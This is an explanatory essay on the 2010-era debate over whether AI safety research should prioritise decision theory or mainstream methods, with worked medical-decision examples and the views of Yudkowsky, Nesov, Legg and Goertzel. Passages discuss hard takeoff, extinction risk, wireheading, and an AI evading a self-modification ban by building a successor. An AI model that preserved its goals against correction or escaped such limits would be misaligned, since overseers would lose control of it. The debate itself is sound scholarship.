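# Decision theory or mainstream AI methods: the dispute over what AI safety researchers should study

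## The four methods and the setting of the dispute in 2010

Around 2010, a small group of researchers argued that people who wanted to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe should prioritize decision theory, the study of which action an agent should take given its beliefs and preferences. Mainstream AI researchers worked mainly on expert systems, Bayesian networks and, increasingly, machine learning. The dispute was over which kind of work would be relevant to the safety of machines far more capable than any that existed then.

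Most of the group had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a San Francisco non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). Its mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would benefit society, and by its own account it was the only organisation then devoted to catastrophic risks from AI. Much of its work was outreach. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people, and LessWrong, an online community for the study of rationality, probability and decision theory, had over 100,000 visitors a month.

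SIAI worried about an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep doing so and soon leave people far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, since a very capable system with goals of its own could find other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. Their remedy was Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. The name goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which tried to describe the cognitive architecture of a benevolent machine. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wanted designers to choose, from all the minds they could build, one that prefers to be friendly,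 rather than add a conscience module that restrains an AI against its preferences.

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues named four research programmes worth starting: Friendly AI theory, the emulation of human brains, models of AI risk, and better institutions for handling dangerous technology. They gave decision theory only a sentence or two, under Friendly AI theory, on proposals for theories that would remain stable when an agent modifies itself. The stronger claim that such work should take priority over machine learning requires further argument about what a designer can know in advance about a machine's behaviour.

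AI's record at the time was mixed. *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, an essay on the state of the field, credits it with a chess program that beat the top-ranked human grandmaster, cars that drove themselves across 132 miles of the Mojave desert, and good machine translation from Spanish, which Google had apparently achieved by feeding huge amounts of data to a statistical learning algorithm. But Go was still hard for computers, self-driving cars were unfit to share a road with human drivers, and translations from Japanese were full of glaring errors. The essay suggests that the successes may have been isolated solutions to problems that turned out to be easier than they looked. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had not yet had the successes that later made it central to the field. SIAI's researchers did see learning as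 a sign of progress. Yudkowsky and his co-authors listed better learning algorithms and enormous datasets among the reasons not to rule out advanced AI in the medium term, though they also suspected that powerful AI would require new insight.

### Expert systems, Bayesian networks and machine learning

A single medical example can show the inputs and outputs of each method. A disease affects 1% of a population. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who do not. A patient from this population tests positive, and her doctor must decide whether to give her a treatment that always cures the disease.

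An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its main parts as a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of a subject, and an inference engine, which applies them to a new case. MYCIN, one of the best-known examples, helped physicians diagnose bacterial infections. *Details of the Consultation System* gives one of its rules in English: if the identity of an organism is uncertain and it is a gram-negative, aerobic rod, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to a certain class. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures the strength of the inference. MYCIN applied the specialists' rules to the findings on a patient and produced conclusions graded in this way.

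For the patient above, a specialist might write a rule under which a positive test is evidence of strength 0.8 for the disease. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz explain in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991) that MYCIN's designers meant this number, the certainty factor, to express how far the evidence should shift a belief. But when the program suggested a treatment, it in effect used the factors as the relative probabilities of the diseases, as though all infections were equally common to begin with. Real diseases often differ in frequency by orders of magnitude. In the example, a positive result is strong evidence, ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but the patient is still probably healthy because the disease is rare. Because the rule depends only on the test result, it would also give 0.8 for a disease that affects 30% of the population, where a positive test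 would raise the probability of illness to 81%.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and their dependencies from which a program can compute probabilities. The builder draws an arrow from one variable to another that depends on it and states, for each variable, how probable its values are given the values of the variables that point to it. These numbers go in, together with whatever someone has observed, and the probability of any other variable comes out. For the patient the network needs only two variables, with an arrow from disease to test result, and the computation is a single use of Bayes's rule:

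P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, use the same figures for breast cancer screening and restate them as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer. Before any training, 68% of the 577 medical students in their study solved a comparable problem stated in counts, but only about a third solved one stated in probabilities.

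A network saves no work when there are only two variables. It helps when there are many findings and many diseases, which may occur together. Henrion and colleagues note that, without simplification, specifying how m findings depend on n diseases takes 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) numbers, or 32,736 for five diseases and ten findings. Early Bayesian programs avoided this by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that the findings are independent of each other once the disease is known. Under those assumptions, the same example needs only 54 numbers, including the priors. The assumptions were crude, but one such program averaged over 90% correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians.

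A network's builder can assume independence where it is plausible and drop that assumption elsewhere. A network also supports reasoning in any direction. Suppose a cold and an allergy can both cause sneezing, and a sneezing person turns out to have a cat nearby. The cat makes an allergy more likely, which in turn makes a cold less likely. This follows from the probabilities in the network, whereas a system of rules that run from symptom to cause needs special additions to reach the same result.

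Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to data, so nobody has to write it by hand. Dietterich (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning*, begins with the standard textbook task, supervised classification. The learner takes training examples, each pairing an object's description with its correct label, and produces a function that assigns labels to new objects. Some learners output a probability for each label instead.

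Suppose a learner of that second sort has the records of 100,000 people from the patient's population. About 1,000 of them had the disease, and 900 of those tested positive. Of the 99,000 without the disease, 8,910 also tested positive. The learner therefore finds 900 sick people among 9,810 positive results, or 9.2%, which matches the network's answer without being given the prior or the error rates. The accuracy of its answer depends on how well the records match the patient. If the records came from a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, the same procedure would give 91%.

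A learner that outputs only the most likely label would classify this patient as healthy, and it would be right for about nine in ten patients like her. Her doctor could still seriously harm her by acting on that label.

### Decision theory and expected utility

What the doctor lacks at this point is any measure of what is at stake. A probability of disease expresses a belief about the patient, as Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) stress in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, and a decision to treat must also weigh the costs and benefits of treating. Decision theory supplies a way to do that. In the usual formulation, which Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, set out for LessWrong readers, a decision problem consists of acts, states of the world and outcomes. The agent chooses the act but does not know the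 state, and the two together fix the outcome. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is then the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

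Utility need not be proportional to money. In the FAQ's example, someone chooses between a million dollars for certain and an even chance of three million or nothing. The gamble has the higher average payoff, $1.5 million, but for a person with no savings, the first million may matter far more than the next two. If this person assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to one million and 1,500 to three million, the certain million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble 750. Refusing the gamble is then rational.

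The doctor can now decide whether to treat the patient. Suppose treatment carries a loss of 5, counting money, side effects and time, and leaving a healthy patient untreated carries a loss of 0. Utility is the negative of loss, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Treatment has a loss of 5 whether or not the patient is ill. She has a 9.2% chance of being ill, so the expected loss from not treating her is 9.2% of the loss from untreated disease.

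| Cost of untreated disease | Probability of disease | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 5 | 9.2 | Treat |
| 50 | 9.2% | 5 | 4.6 | Do not treat |

The Bayesian network gives the same output in both rows, and the decision changes only because the utilities differ. In the first row, the right action is to treat the patient even though they are probably healthy, so acting on the most likely label would be a mistake.

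Physicians have long had a general version of this calculation, Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With an untreated cost of 100, B is 95 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5%. With an untreated cost of 50, B falls to 45 and the threshold rises to 10%. The patient's 9.2% probability of disease is above the first threshold and below the second.

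Doctors have rarely used the model with patients. Nixon and colleagues attribute this to its requirement that every cost and benefit be quantified beforehand. They ask instead how much worse undertreatment would have to be than overtreatment to justify treatment at the given probability. For this patient, the answer is 9.9 times. A doctor may be able to judge whether undertreatment is that much worse without assigning a number to each outcome. The same difficulty arises throughout decision theory. It specifies how an agent should act given its probabilities and utilities, but somebody or something else must provide them.

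### How the methods fit together

Since the methods do different jobs, a designer can combine them, and AI researchers had been doing so for decades. In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed what decision theory could contribute to expert systems, from representing knowledge to explaining results. In their 1991 adaptation of that survey, they describe how decision theory went out of fashion in AI and came back. The earliest diagnostic programs were explicitly Bayesian. Many researchers then lost interest, partly because they thought decision theory was hopelessly intractable and not expressive enough to capture the structure of human knowledge, and rule-based systems became dominant. Even the developers of MYCIN had intended its certainty factors to approximate a probabilistic ideal that they believed was unattainable.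 Bayesian networks made much of that ideal attainable, and interest in decision theory revived.

The survey's clearest case of a hybrid is the influence diagram, which adds choices and utilities to a Bayesian network. Henrion and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who has heart disease and may need bypass surgery. Ovals stand for uncertainties, such as the state of the arteries or a future heart attack. Two rectangles stand for the decisions whether to image the arteries with an angiogram and whether to operate. A diamond stands for the value of the outcome to this patient, which depends on length of life, quality of life and cost. An arrow into a decision shows what the doctor will know when making it, so the diagram shows that any angiogram result arrives before the choice about surgery. Without the decisions and values, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network. Adding a rectangle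 for treatment and a diamond for cost to the two variables in the earlier example of a positive test produces an influence diagram that yields both rows of the table.

Machine learning combines with decision theory just as easily. If a learner outputs probabilities, they can be combined with a cost matrix, a table of the cost of each kind of mistake. Dietterich observes that a patient can then supply her own costs at the moment of decision. The alternative is to learn a policy, a direct mapping from observations to actions. A policy for deciding whether to treat a patient has the costs assumed in training built into it, so a patient for whom the disease costs 50 where the training assumed 100 would need a different policy. Researchers still often preferred to learn a policy directly, and Dietterich gives good reasons for doing so. A direct method makes fewer assumptions about how the data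 arise, runs faster, and can devote all its learning to the task.

In reinforcement learning, the learner observes the state of its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a number as a reward. Its goal is a policy that maximises the expected long-term sum of rewards. In the medical case, it would treat some patients with positive tests and leave others untreated, receiving −5 for each treatment, −100 for each untreated case of the disease and 0 for each healthy person left untreated. Over many patients, it would find that treating those with a positive test gives an average reward of −5 and leaving them untreated gives about −9.2, so it would settle on treatment. This method maximises expected utility by learning from experience, with rewards in place of utilities, but it does not supply the rewards itself.

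David Poole, a computer scientist in the AI mainstream, drew the same line. In *Agents, Decisions, Beliefs, Preferences, Science and Politics*, Poole (2006) wrote that what an agent should do depends on its capabilities, beliefs and preferences, and that machine learning can supply the beliefs but cannot settle what is good or bad. SIAI's researchers had suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. The two positions are compatible, because a machine can learn what people value as a fact about the world, but its designers must still decide whether it should act on what it has learned.

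By 2010, decision theory was a standard tool in AI. Stone (2003), in *Agents in the Real World*, used decision models as the most straightforward illustration of how to design an agent, and noted that AI had adopted them from fields such as business management and medicine. Few of their colleagues would have had reason to object if SIAI's researchers had only wanted machines to weigh probabilities and utilities.

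They wanted work on problems that the standard theory leaves unsolved. The formula suits the medical case because whether the patient has the disease does not depend on what sort of decision-maker her doctor is, and because the doctor will reason tomorrow much as today. Without the first condition, it is unclear how to read "the probability of an outcome if the agent takes this action", as a puzzle called Newcomb's problem shows. Without the second, the agent must judge whether a changed version of itself would decide well. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems addressed to LessWrong readers, includes both difficulties. One entry calls for a decision theory that handles Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. Another calls for a "reflective" theory that would let an agent about to alter its own decision mechanism make sure that the change would not lower its expected utility.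 The preparation for such work had little in common with a machine learning researcher's training. *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* recommended textbooks on logic, set theory, topology and category theory.

SIAI also had very few people. Its 2011 plan was to invite four to eight more research associates in AI, decision theory and neighbouring fields, and to hire two more full-time researchers if yearly fundraising grew by $500,000. Each person who worked on the foundations of decision theory therefore made up a noticeable share of the institute's capacity, and was unavailable to work on the learning methods that the rest of the field was improving.

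## The case for putting decision theory first

Between 2009 and 2012, supporters of putting decision theory first made their case in a reading list, an interview and arguments on LessWrong. No single paper sets out why a small institute should spend so much of its capacity on the subject, and supporters' reasons differed. Some hoped that decision theory would show what it means for an AI to have the right goal. Yudkowsky mainly wanted to use it to keep that goal intact while the AI rewrote itself. Supporters also thought that the work was less likely than most AI research to help anyone build something dangerous, and that it was a good way to find researchers.

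### Defining the goal before seeking an efficient program

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor who worked on decision theory, compiled *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* in autumn 2010. For decision theory he chose Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, a draft by Yudkowsky on timeless decision theory (his proposed replacement for the standard theory) and thirteen LessWrong posts, several about puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. The list then gives ten mathematics textbooks, arranged so that someone with a rusty technical background could reach graduate level through self-study. It has no textbook on machine learning or any other branch of AI. The closest item is a post on how the ideas of Judea Pearl, the main developer of Bayesian networks, help explain what an agent "could" have done.

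One reader complained that none of the references mentioned existing AI research, and asked whether this mathematics had ever helped with a practical problem such as vision or language. Nesov replied that the main mystery of Friendly AI was how to define its goal. He said that efficient implementation came later and depended on the answer, and that there was no point in learning to solve a problem efficiently if nobody wanted it solved.

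In the earlier medical example, the doctor or her patient can judge how bad it would be to leave the disease untreated. For an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, somebody would have to supply a similar judgment for every outcome it could cause, including ones no one has imagined.

The reader replied that any advanced AI would need a model of human behaviour, and that if it could predict how people would feel in a given situation, it could search for the situation they would be most enthusiastic about. Machine learning seemed well suited to the task, since it could use data on people to fit a function from situations to feelings. Nesov thought this approach contributed nothing to Friendly AI.

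Another participant tried to rescue the proposal by having the function predict how a person would feel about a situation after hearing about it and all the alternatives. One objection was that whatever maximised this estimate would be a "wireheading stimulus", something that triggers the feeling directly, as an electrode in the brain might, and nobody would want an AI to produce it. Another was that the person would be judging a verbal description, while the AI has to evaluate whole possible worlds, which contain far more than a human can take in. The participant doubted that a description could act as a wireheading stimulus, but granted that the possibility might be enough to rule the method out.

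Nesov then proposed a thought experiment that removed the practical obstacles. Researchers would have an oracle for questions of mathematical proof and a million uploaded human minds living in a virtual world, and could run and restart any experiment on them. He argued that they still would not know how to approach building a Friendly AI, because they would not know how to interpret the results. If he was right, no improvement in prediction could make up for the missing definition. The thought experiment gives much less support to his further belief that researchers should look for that definition in decision theory.

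*So You Want to Save the World* objects more narrowly that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since human goals do not have that form, it argues, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would diverge from what people want. The essay calls instead for "value learners", which Daniel Dewey had described in 2011 as agents that start without knowing the utility function they are to maximise and have to learn it. On this view, a safe AI would still do a great deal of learning, but theory was needed to specify what it should learn. The essay describes Dewey's paper as only a first step.

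### A plan in stages, and a verdict on machine learning

In a December 2010 LessWrong discussion, a contributor explained how work on decision theory might lead to a definition of the goal. Researchers would first find out what data specifies a decision problem and how an agent solving the problem holds that data. They would then learn how to elicit the data from particular agents, such as humans, which would define the human decision problem. Only then would they develop an algorithm efficient enough to keep solving that problem and work out how best to collect the data it needed.

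The first step is easy for the doctor's choice, where the data are the possible acts, the probabilities and the utilities. The next step is harder, even in this small case. A record of her past treatments would show that she left some patients untreated, but a program with only that record could not determine whether she thought the disease unlikely, thought the treatment unpleasant or made a mistake. Each explanation gives her a different utility function, and the program needs some principle for choosing among them.

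The general form of this difficulty is how to define preference given an arbitrary agent's program, using a notion of preference broad enough to include the human kind. Nesov called this "the impossible problem", and his best guess at a productive subgoal was developing decision theory. Existing methods for inferring preferences from choices fell well short. Economists and computer scientists had applied them only to narrow ranges of preference, such as those needed for a particular decision-support system. *So You Want to Save the World* also notes that people's choices violate the axioms of utility theory, so humans may not have coherent utility functions to extract.

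Since the plan leaves efficient algorithms until last, most of machine learning would become useful only near the end. Nesov drew that conclusion in a 2011 comment. He judged machine learning, and in particular graphical models (the family that includes Bayesian networks), to be "mostly useless (beyond the basics)" for deciding what a Friendly AI should want. He said the same of philosophy, game theory, algorithmic complexity, cognitive science, neuroscience and AI in general, and thought only pure mathematics potentially useful.

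Several readers were surprised to find neuroscience there, since an AI that is to act on human values might seem to need facts about human brains. They were told that even complete knowledge of the brain would not help yet, because nobody had the conceptual insight to turn it into something useful. This is the same argument as the one about the million uploaded minds. It also explains the words "beyond the basics". Nesov thought the learning methods would be just as unhelpful for this purpose even if they worked perfectly, so his argument did not require them to be weak.

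The verdict rested largely on the judgement of people who had spent some time on the problem. One participant remarked that many subjects seem relevant only until one has studied the problem for a few years. Another replied that many relevant subjects may not seem relevant until one has spent a few years studying them in connection with the problem, and that people who had dismissed them might never do so. Neither side had results that could settle the matter.

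Nesov wrote in 2011 that decision theory had hardly advanced since he compiled his list. He said researchers did not understand its central idea, that an agent may control facts which its action does not cause. Ambient decision theory, the version he had been working on, made the idea more concrete by having the agent prove theorems about the consequences of its actions. But it became useless wherever complete proofs were unavailable, which was almost everywhere outside very simple thought experiments. He thought that just stating the problem clearly enough for mathematicians on LessWrong to understand it would be an important milestone.

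Nesov's choice of mathematics was also provisional. A reader who knew mathematical logic well had no idea how category theory, the subject of several of the ten textbooks, could bear on the goals of an AI. In November 2011 Nesov added a note to *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* saying he no longer endorsed the mathematics list's scope and emphasis, or some of its entries. He still regarded the LessWrong posts on decision theory as current and still put decision theory first, but he was less sure what training it required.

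*So You Want to Save the World* gives mainstream methods a larger role than Nesov's verdict might suggest. One of its open problems is to find the best computable approximation to ideal Bayesian reasoning. The essay cites a 1990 proof that inference in unrestricted Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist, and a 1993 proof that approximate inference is NP-hard too. It then lists the usual workarounds, which were everyday tools in machine learning: random sampling, variational approximation (solving a simpler but similar problem) and belief propagation. The essay includes them because a Friendly AI with an inaccurate model of the world would fail to do friendly things however good its goals were. This is consistent with Nesov's verdict, which concerned only the content of the goals, but it means the case for decision theory was strongest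 for that part of the safety problem and weaker for the rest.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky worked on decision theory more to understand how an agent could keep a goal than to find one for it. His top theoretical priority was a reflective decision theory, which would have to cover an agent's changes to itself, even to the part that makes the changes. He explained why in an interview that the mathematician John Baez published in 2011. According to Baez's comment in *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3*, a LessWrong discussion, the interview took place in the autumn of 2010.

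Yudkowsky asked Baez to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because taking it would lead to deaths, which he does not want. In the same way, an agent that maximises expected utility and can modify itself should choose modifications that preserve its utility function, since a future self with other aims would do worse by its present standards. Yudkowsky stressed that this argument was informal. When he tried to make it exact, the existing formalisms went into infinite loops when the agent modified the part of itself that does the modifying. Löb's theorem, a theorem of logic, was also an obstacle for an agent that wanted to trust its own proofs. He said a solution would let designers build a self-improving AI and know that it would keep whatever utility function it started with.

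A LessWrong reader proposed avoiding the problem by forbidding the AI to alter its own code. Designers would prove that a fixed program is friendly, switch it on, later ask it to design a more powerful successor, and check that design too. Others replied that the ban would be hard to enforce. A program whose source code never changes can still alter the data structures and rules of thumb it builds up while running, or write a new and better AI instead of improving itself. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to do so, because more intelligence devoted to the goal makes success more likely. And unless the first system already aimed to preserve its goals, nobody could count on its successor to share them.

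Yudkowsky's ambition was to turn a finished decision theory into a working AI. *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, another LessWrong discussion, records his plan to immerse himself in the decision theory of self-modifying systems, and then to "finish the decision theory and implement it and run the AI". If all went well, that would be victory. The same page reproduces his comment of 12 October 2009: "if you had the complete decision process, you could run it as an AI". He added that if he had it, he would already be writing the code.

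One reader of the interview asked whether somebody would still have to give an AI the right utility function, even with a proof that the AI would keep the one it had. The reader also assumed that the decision theory would need an efficient way to approximate its answers in real situations. Yudkowsky discussed the first point later in the interview, telling Baez that getting an AI's values slightly wrong could destroy almost everything worth having. His example was an alien species that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom, and whose civilisation might consist of a single peak experience repeated over and over. He wanted an AI to do what people would decide they wanted from it if they knew what it knew, had as much time to think, understood their own psychology as well as it did, and had no failures of self-control. He had called an earlier version of this proposal coherent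 extrapolated volition.

A Friendly AI would therefore need a stable decision theory as well as the right goals. One LessWrong contributor described defining what the AI should do as half of the problem and proving that it would not change its goals as the other half. Another understood Yudkowsky to consider the second half substantially easier. If so, an institute that put decision theory first was starting with the easier problem. Nesov's staged plan offers one reason to do so anyway, because it treats decision theory as the route to defining the AI's goals as well. Yudkowsky's reason did not depend on that. He argued that even a perfect statement of human values would be useless if the machine lost it while rewriting itself.

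Decision theorists on LessWrong did not all share his sense of urgency about self-modification. One had given it a lower priority and was treating an AI as something that takes a single action, which he said dealt with goal stability more or less automatically. The reply was that he had set aside an issue he admitted he did not understand, hoping the AI would handle it, without describing an algorithm known to do so. They also differed in how much they expected to achieve. Nesov wrote around August 2010 that he did not expect himself, Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's collaborator Marcello Herreshoff or the decision theorist Wei Dai to solve the whole problem. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about his ability to contribute technically, but expected some progress over the years, and greater contributions from people who had yet to join.

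The aim remained after the institute changed its name. A later short biography on the website Edge, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, still listed, as a leading concern, a reflective decision theory for agents that rewrite their own code while keeping their preferences stable.

### More help to safe AI than to dangerous AI

Any advance in AI might help careless developers as well as careful ones, so SIAI's researchers had to ask which problems, if solved, would help the careful ones most. The question came up on LessWrong in an argument about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. By then SIAI was supporting research associates who worked mainly on decision theory, and one participant asked why it should advance that subject rather than brain imaging.

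The participant who answered thought that an AI with a flawed decision theory could still work, but that an AI that people could trust with great power ought to have a correct one. Better decision theory would therefore be essential to a developer who cared about safety but of little use to one who cared only about making a powerful machine. Advances in brain imaging, by contrast, would become publicly available and speed up every emulation project, safe or not. The participant said Yudkowsky believed that decision theory was among the topics that help Friendly AI most relative to how much they help harmful AI.

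A good ratio is not enough to make the work worthwhile, as the first participant pointed out. Suppose it makes Friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. If *f* and *u* are the probabilities of the two outcomes without the work, Friendly AI gains 9*f* and unfriendly AI gains 0.1*u*. Counting a percentage point of each as equally important, the work does more good than harm only if

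9*f* > 0.1*u*, or *f* > *u*/90

Suppose the research would make Friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI 1.1 times as likely. If the probability of unfriendly AI starts at 45%, it rises to 49.5%, and the research breaks even when the probability of Friendly AI starts at 0.5%. Someone who starts with 2% for Friendly AI should welcome the research, because it raises that probability to 20%. Someone who starts with 0.1% should not, because an increase to 1% is smaller than the 4.5-point increase for unfriendly AI.

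The defender of decision theory accepted that the conclusion would change if Friendly AI research had almost no chance of success and decision theory were central to building any kind of AI. He would call it fairly central if it gave unfriendly AI even a 10% boost, but most people seemed to think it was a very small part of building AI. The questioner agreed that it was probably a small part, but had never heard a strong argument for this. General AI might be within reach given the right decision theory and a few other pieces of technology.

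Yudkowsky's 2009 remark makes this worry harder to dismiss. If a complete decision process could be run as an AI, then a finished theory would be a large part of that AI, and a careless group could build it with any goal. While the theory is incomplete, a partial result about Newcomb's problem or self-reference gives little help to a company that wants a working product, though it may be a necessary step towards a safe design. But the argument from differential benefit becomes weaker as the research approaches its goal.

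*So You Want to Save the World* acknowledges that most of the work it recommends on safe architectures, including decision theory, would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to develop. It recommends the work anyway, arguing that friendly AI seems impossible without it and that if nobody does it, unfriendly AI is the only kind anyone can build. This argument from necessity does not require the work to help friendly AI more than unfriendly AI, but it does require that decision theory be indispensable to safe AI and that somebody careful finish it in time to use it.

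Another argument was that few other people were working on the problem. Yudkowsky told Baez that anyone who wanted to do the most good should look for a problem with high impact, high variance, possible points of leverage and few other people on it. He thought no other problem realistically competed with stable goals in self-improving AI on any three of these criteria. Machine learning might well have had as large an impact, but it already employed many able people, so a handful more from SIAI would have made little difference.

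Supporters also expected decision theory to help with recruitment. In the exchange about brain imaging, its defender said that the institute could use the subject to display technical skill, show that progress was possible, and give prospective Friendly AI researchers something to practise on. Yudkowsky himself felt the need for such people. He had watched Herreshoff prove in thirty seconds a result that he himself had failed to prove in an hour. He expected 95% of the difficulty to be in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, but he suspected that he would have to get better at proofs even to do that, and he planned to spend at least a year studying mathematics.

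He also wanted to influence people who would never join. He told Baez that careless developers had the easier task because they could ignore clean design and stable goals, so the most able researchers needed to either work on a cautious project or stay out of the field. He therefore hoped that anyone who announced a self-improving AI would have to explain how its goals would survive a billion modifications, and would be scorned if they could not. People would then be able to use questions from decision theory to test others' projects, even before anyone had answered those questions.

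There is little evidence that this approach attracted and tested talent. Baez wrote in *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3* that the interview had helped him choose something new that used his mathematics over environmentalism "in the customary sense", but he did not say that he had taken up decision theory. A reader of Nesov's list, who was prepared to work on Friendly AI directly or to earn money and donate it, asked whether getting through all the mathematics would be a sign of aptitude for the research. Nesov could not promise that the textbooks would lead to any results. He said he was reading them himself because he knew how to read textbooks but not how to make progress on Friendly AI.

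## The objections of people who built AI systems

Several researchers who were trying to build intelligent machines read SIAI's arguments closely and rejected its priorities. Two of the best known, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, accepted that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, but they thought safety researchers needed real designs to study and doubted that a small group of theorists would produce anything a programmer could use. Yudkowsky and Nesov answered many of these objections, mostly in comment threads.

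### Safety without a design

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had stopped trying to write an AI. In late 2002 he concluded that the designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He decided not to write code until he knew the result would be safe, although he thought this lowered his standing among researchers who respected only people with a program or a plan to start one.

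Legg replied in the comments that this strategy was itself risky. He had recently completed a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so another group would probably build one before a group that insisted on solving safety first.

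In a later interview, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work. He thought they could usefully consider some theoretical issues in advance, but that abstract analysis without a grounded understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". The medical programs described earlier show why the design matters. If an expert system recommends the wrong treatment, someone can look for the faulty rule. A program that learned from rewards has no such rule to inspect, and its mistake may come from the rewards, the patients it learned from or the learning algorithm.

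Yudkowsky denied that safety was something to add to a finished design. He told Legg that Friendly AI problems were AGI problems with large parts of the space of possible designs ruled out as unstable. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal to any project that ignored them, and that other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. This is a good answer if the problems arise in any design, as the problem of keeping a goal through self-modification might. It is weaker for faults specific to one learning method, which nobody could study before choosing that method.

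Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that SIAI was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". He would therefore rather see someone launch a machine that would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone than one whose builders had never considered safety. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

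Nesov objected that last-minute safety work might gain nothing. He compared it to guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who knows 100 of the bits has 2⁵⁰ possibilities left, about a quadrillion. Finding ten more bits cuts that to about a trillion, a thousandfold improvement that is still useless for a single guess. Another reader expected a range of better and worse outcomes, which would make partial safety worth having. Nesov granted that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success would count as a poor Friendly AI design, and that people should use it if disaster were otherwise nearly certain. But he doubted that anyone could know this about a machine they did not understand.

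In 2009, shortly before he helped start DeepMind, Legg compared SIAI's approach to betting on one highly constrained horse. He proposed instead a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team began to succeed, the whole effort would shift to making that team's design safe.

### Goertzel's case against waiting for a proof

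Goertzel had closer ties to SIAI. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid for the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and for a while he held the title of SIAI's Director of Research. In October 2010, SIAI sympathisers filled the comments on his blog with warnings that building AGI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everybody. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

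The Scary Idea was that anyone who made progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from what he had heard. In his version, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into something with no respect for them. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself explosively, in what he called a hard takeoff. Unless it had started from a provably friendly design, the result would probably leave no room for humans.

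He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, which would leave time to study weaker systems. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI for destruction.

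Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. A proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, and scientists' understanding of those laws changes. It also needs an exact goal, but human values are "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and people grasp them largely through experience and empathy. He had sketched a system called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

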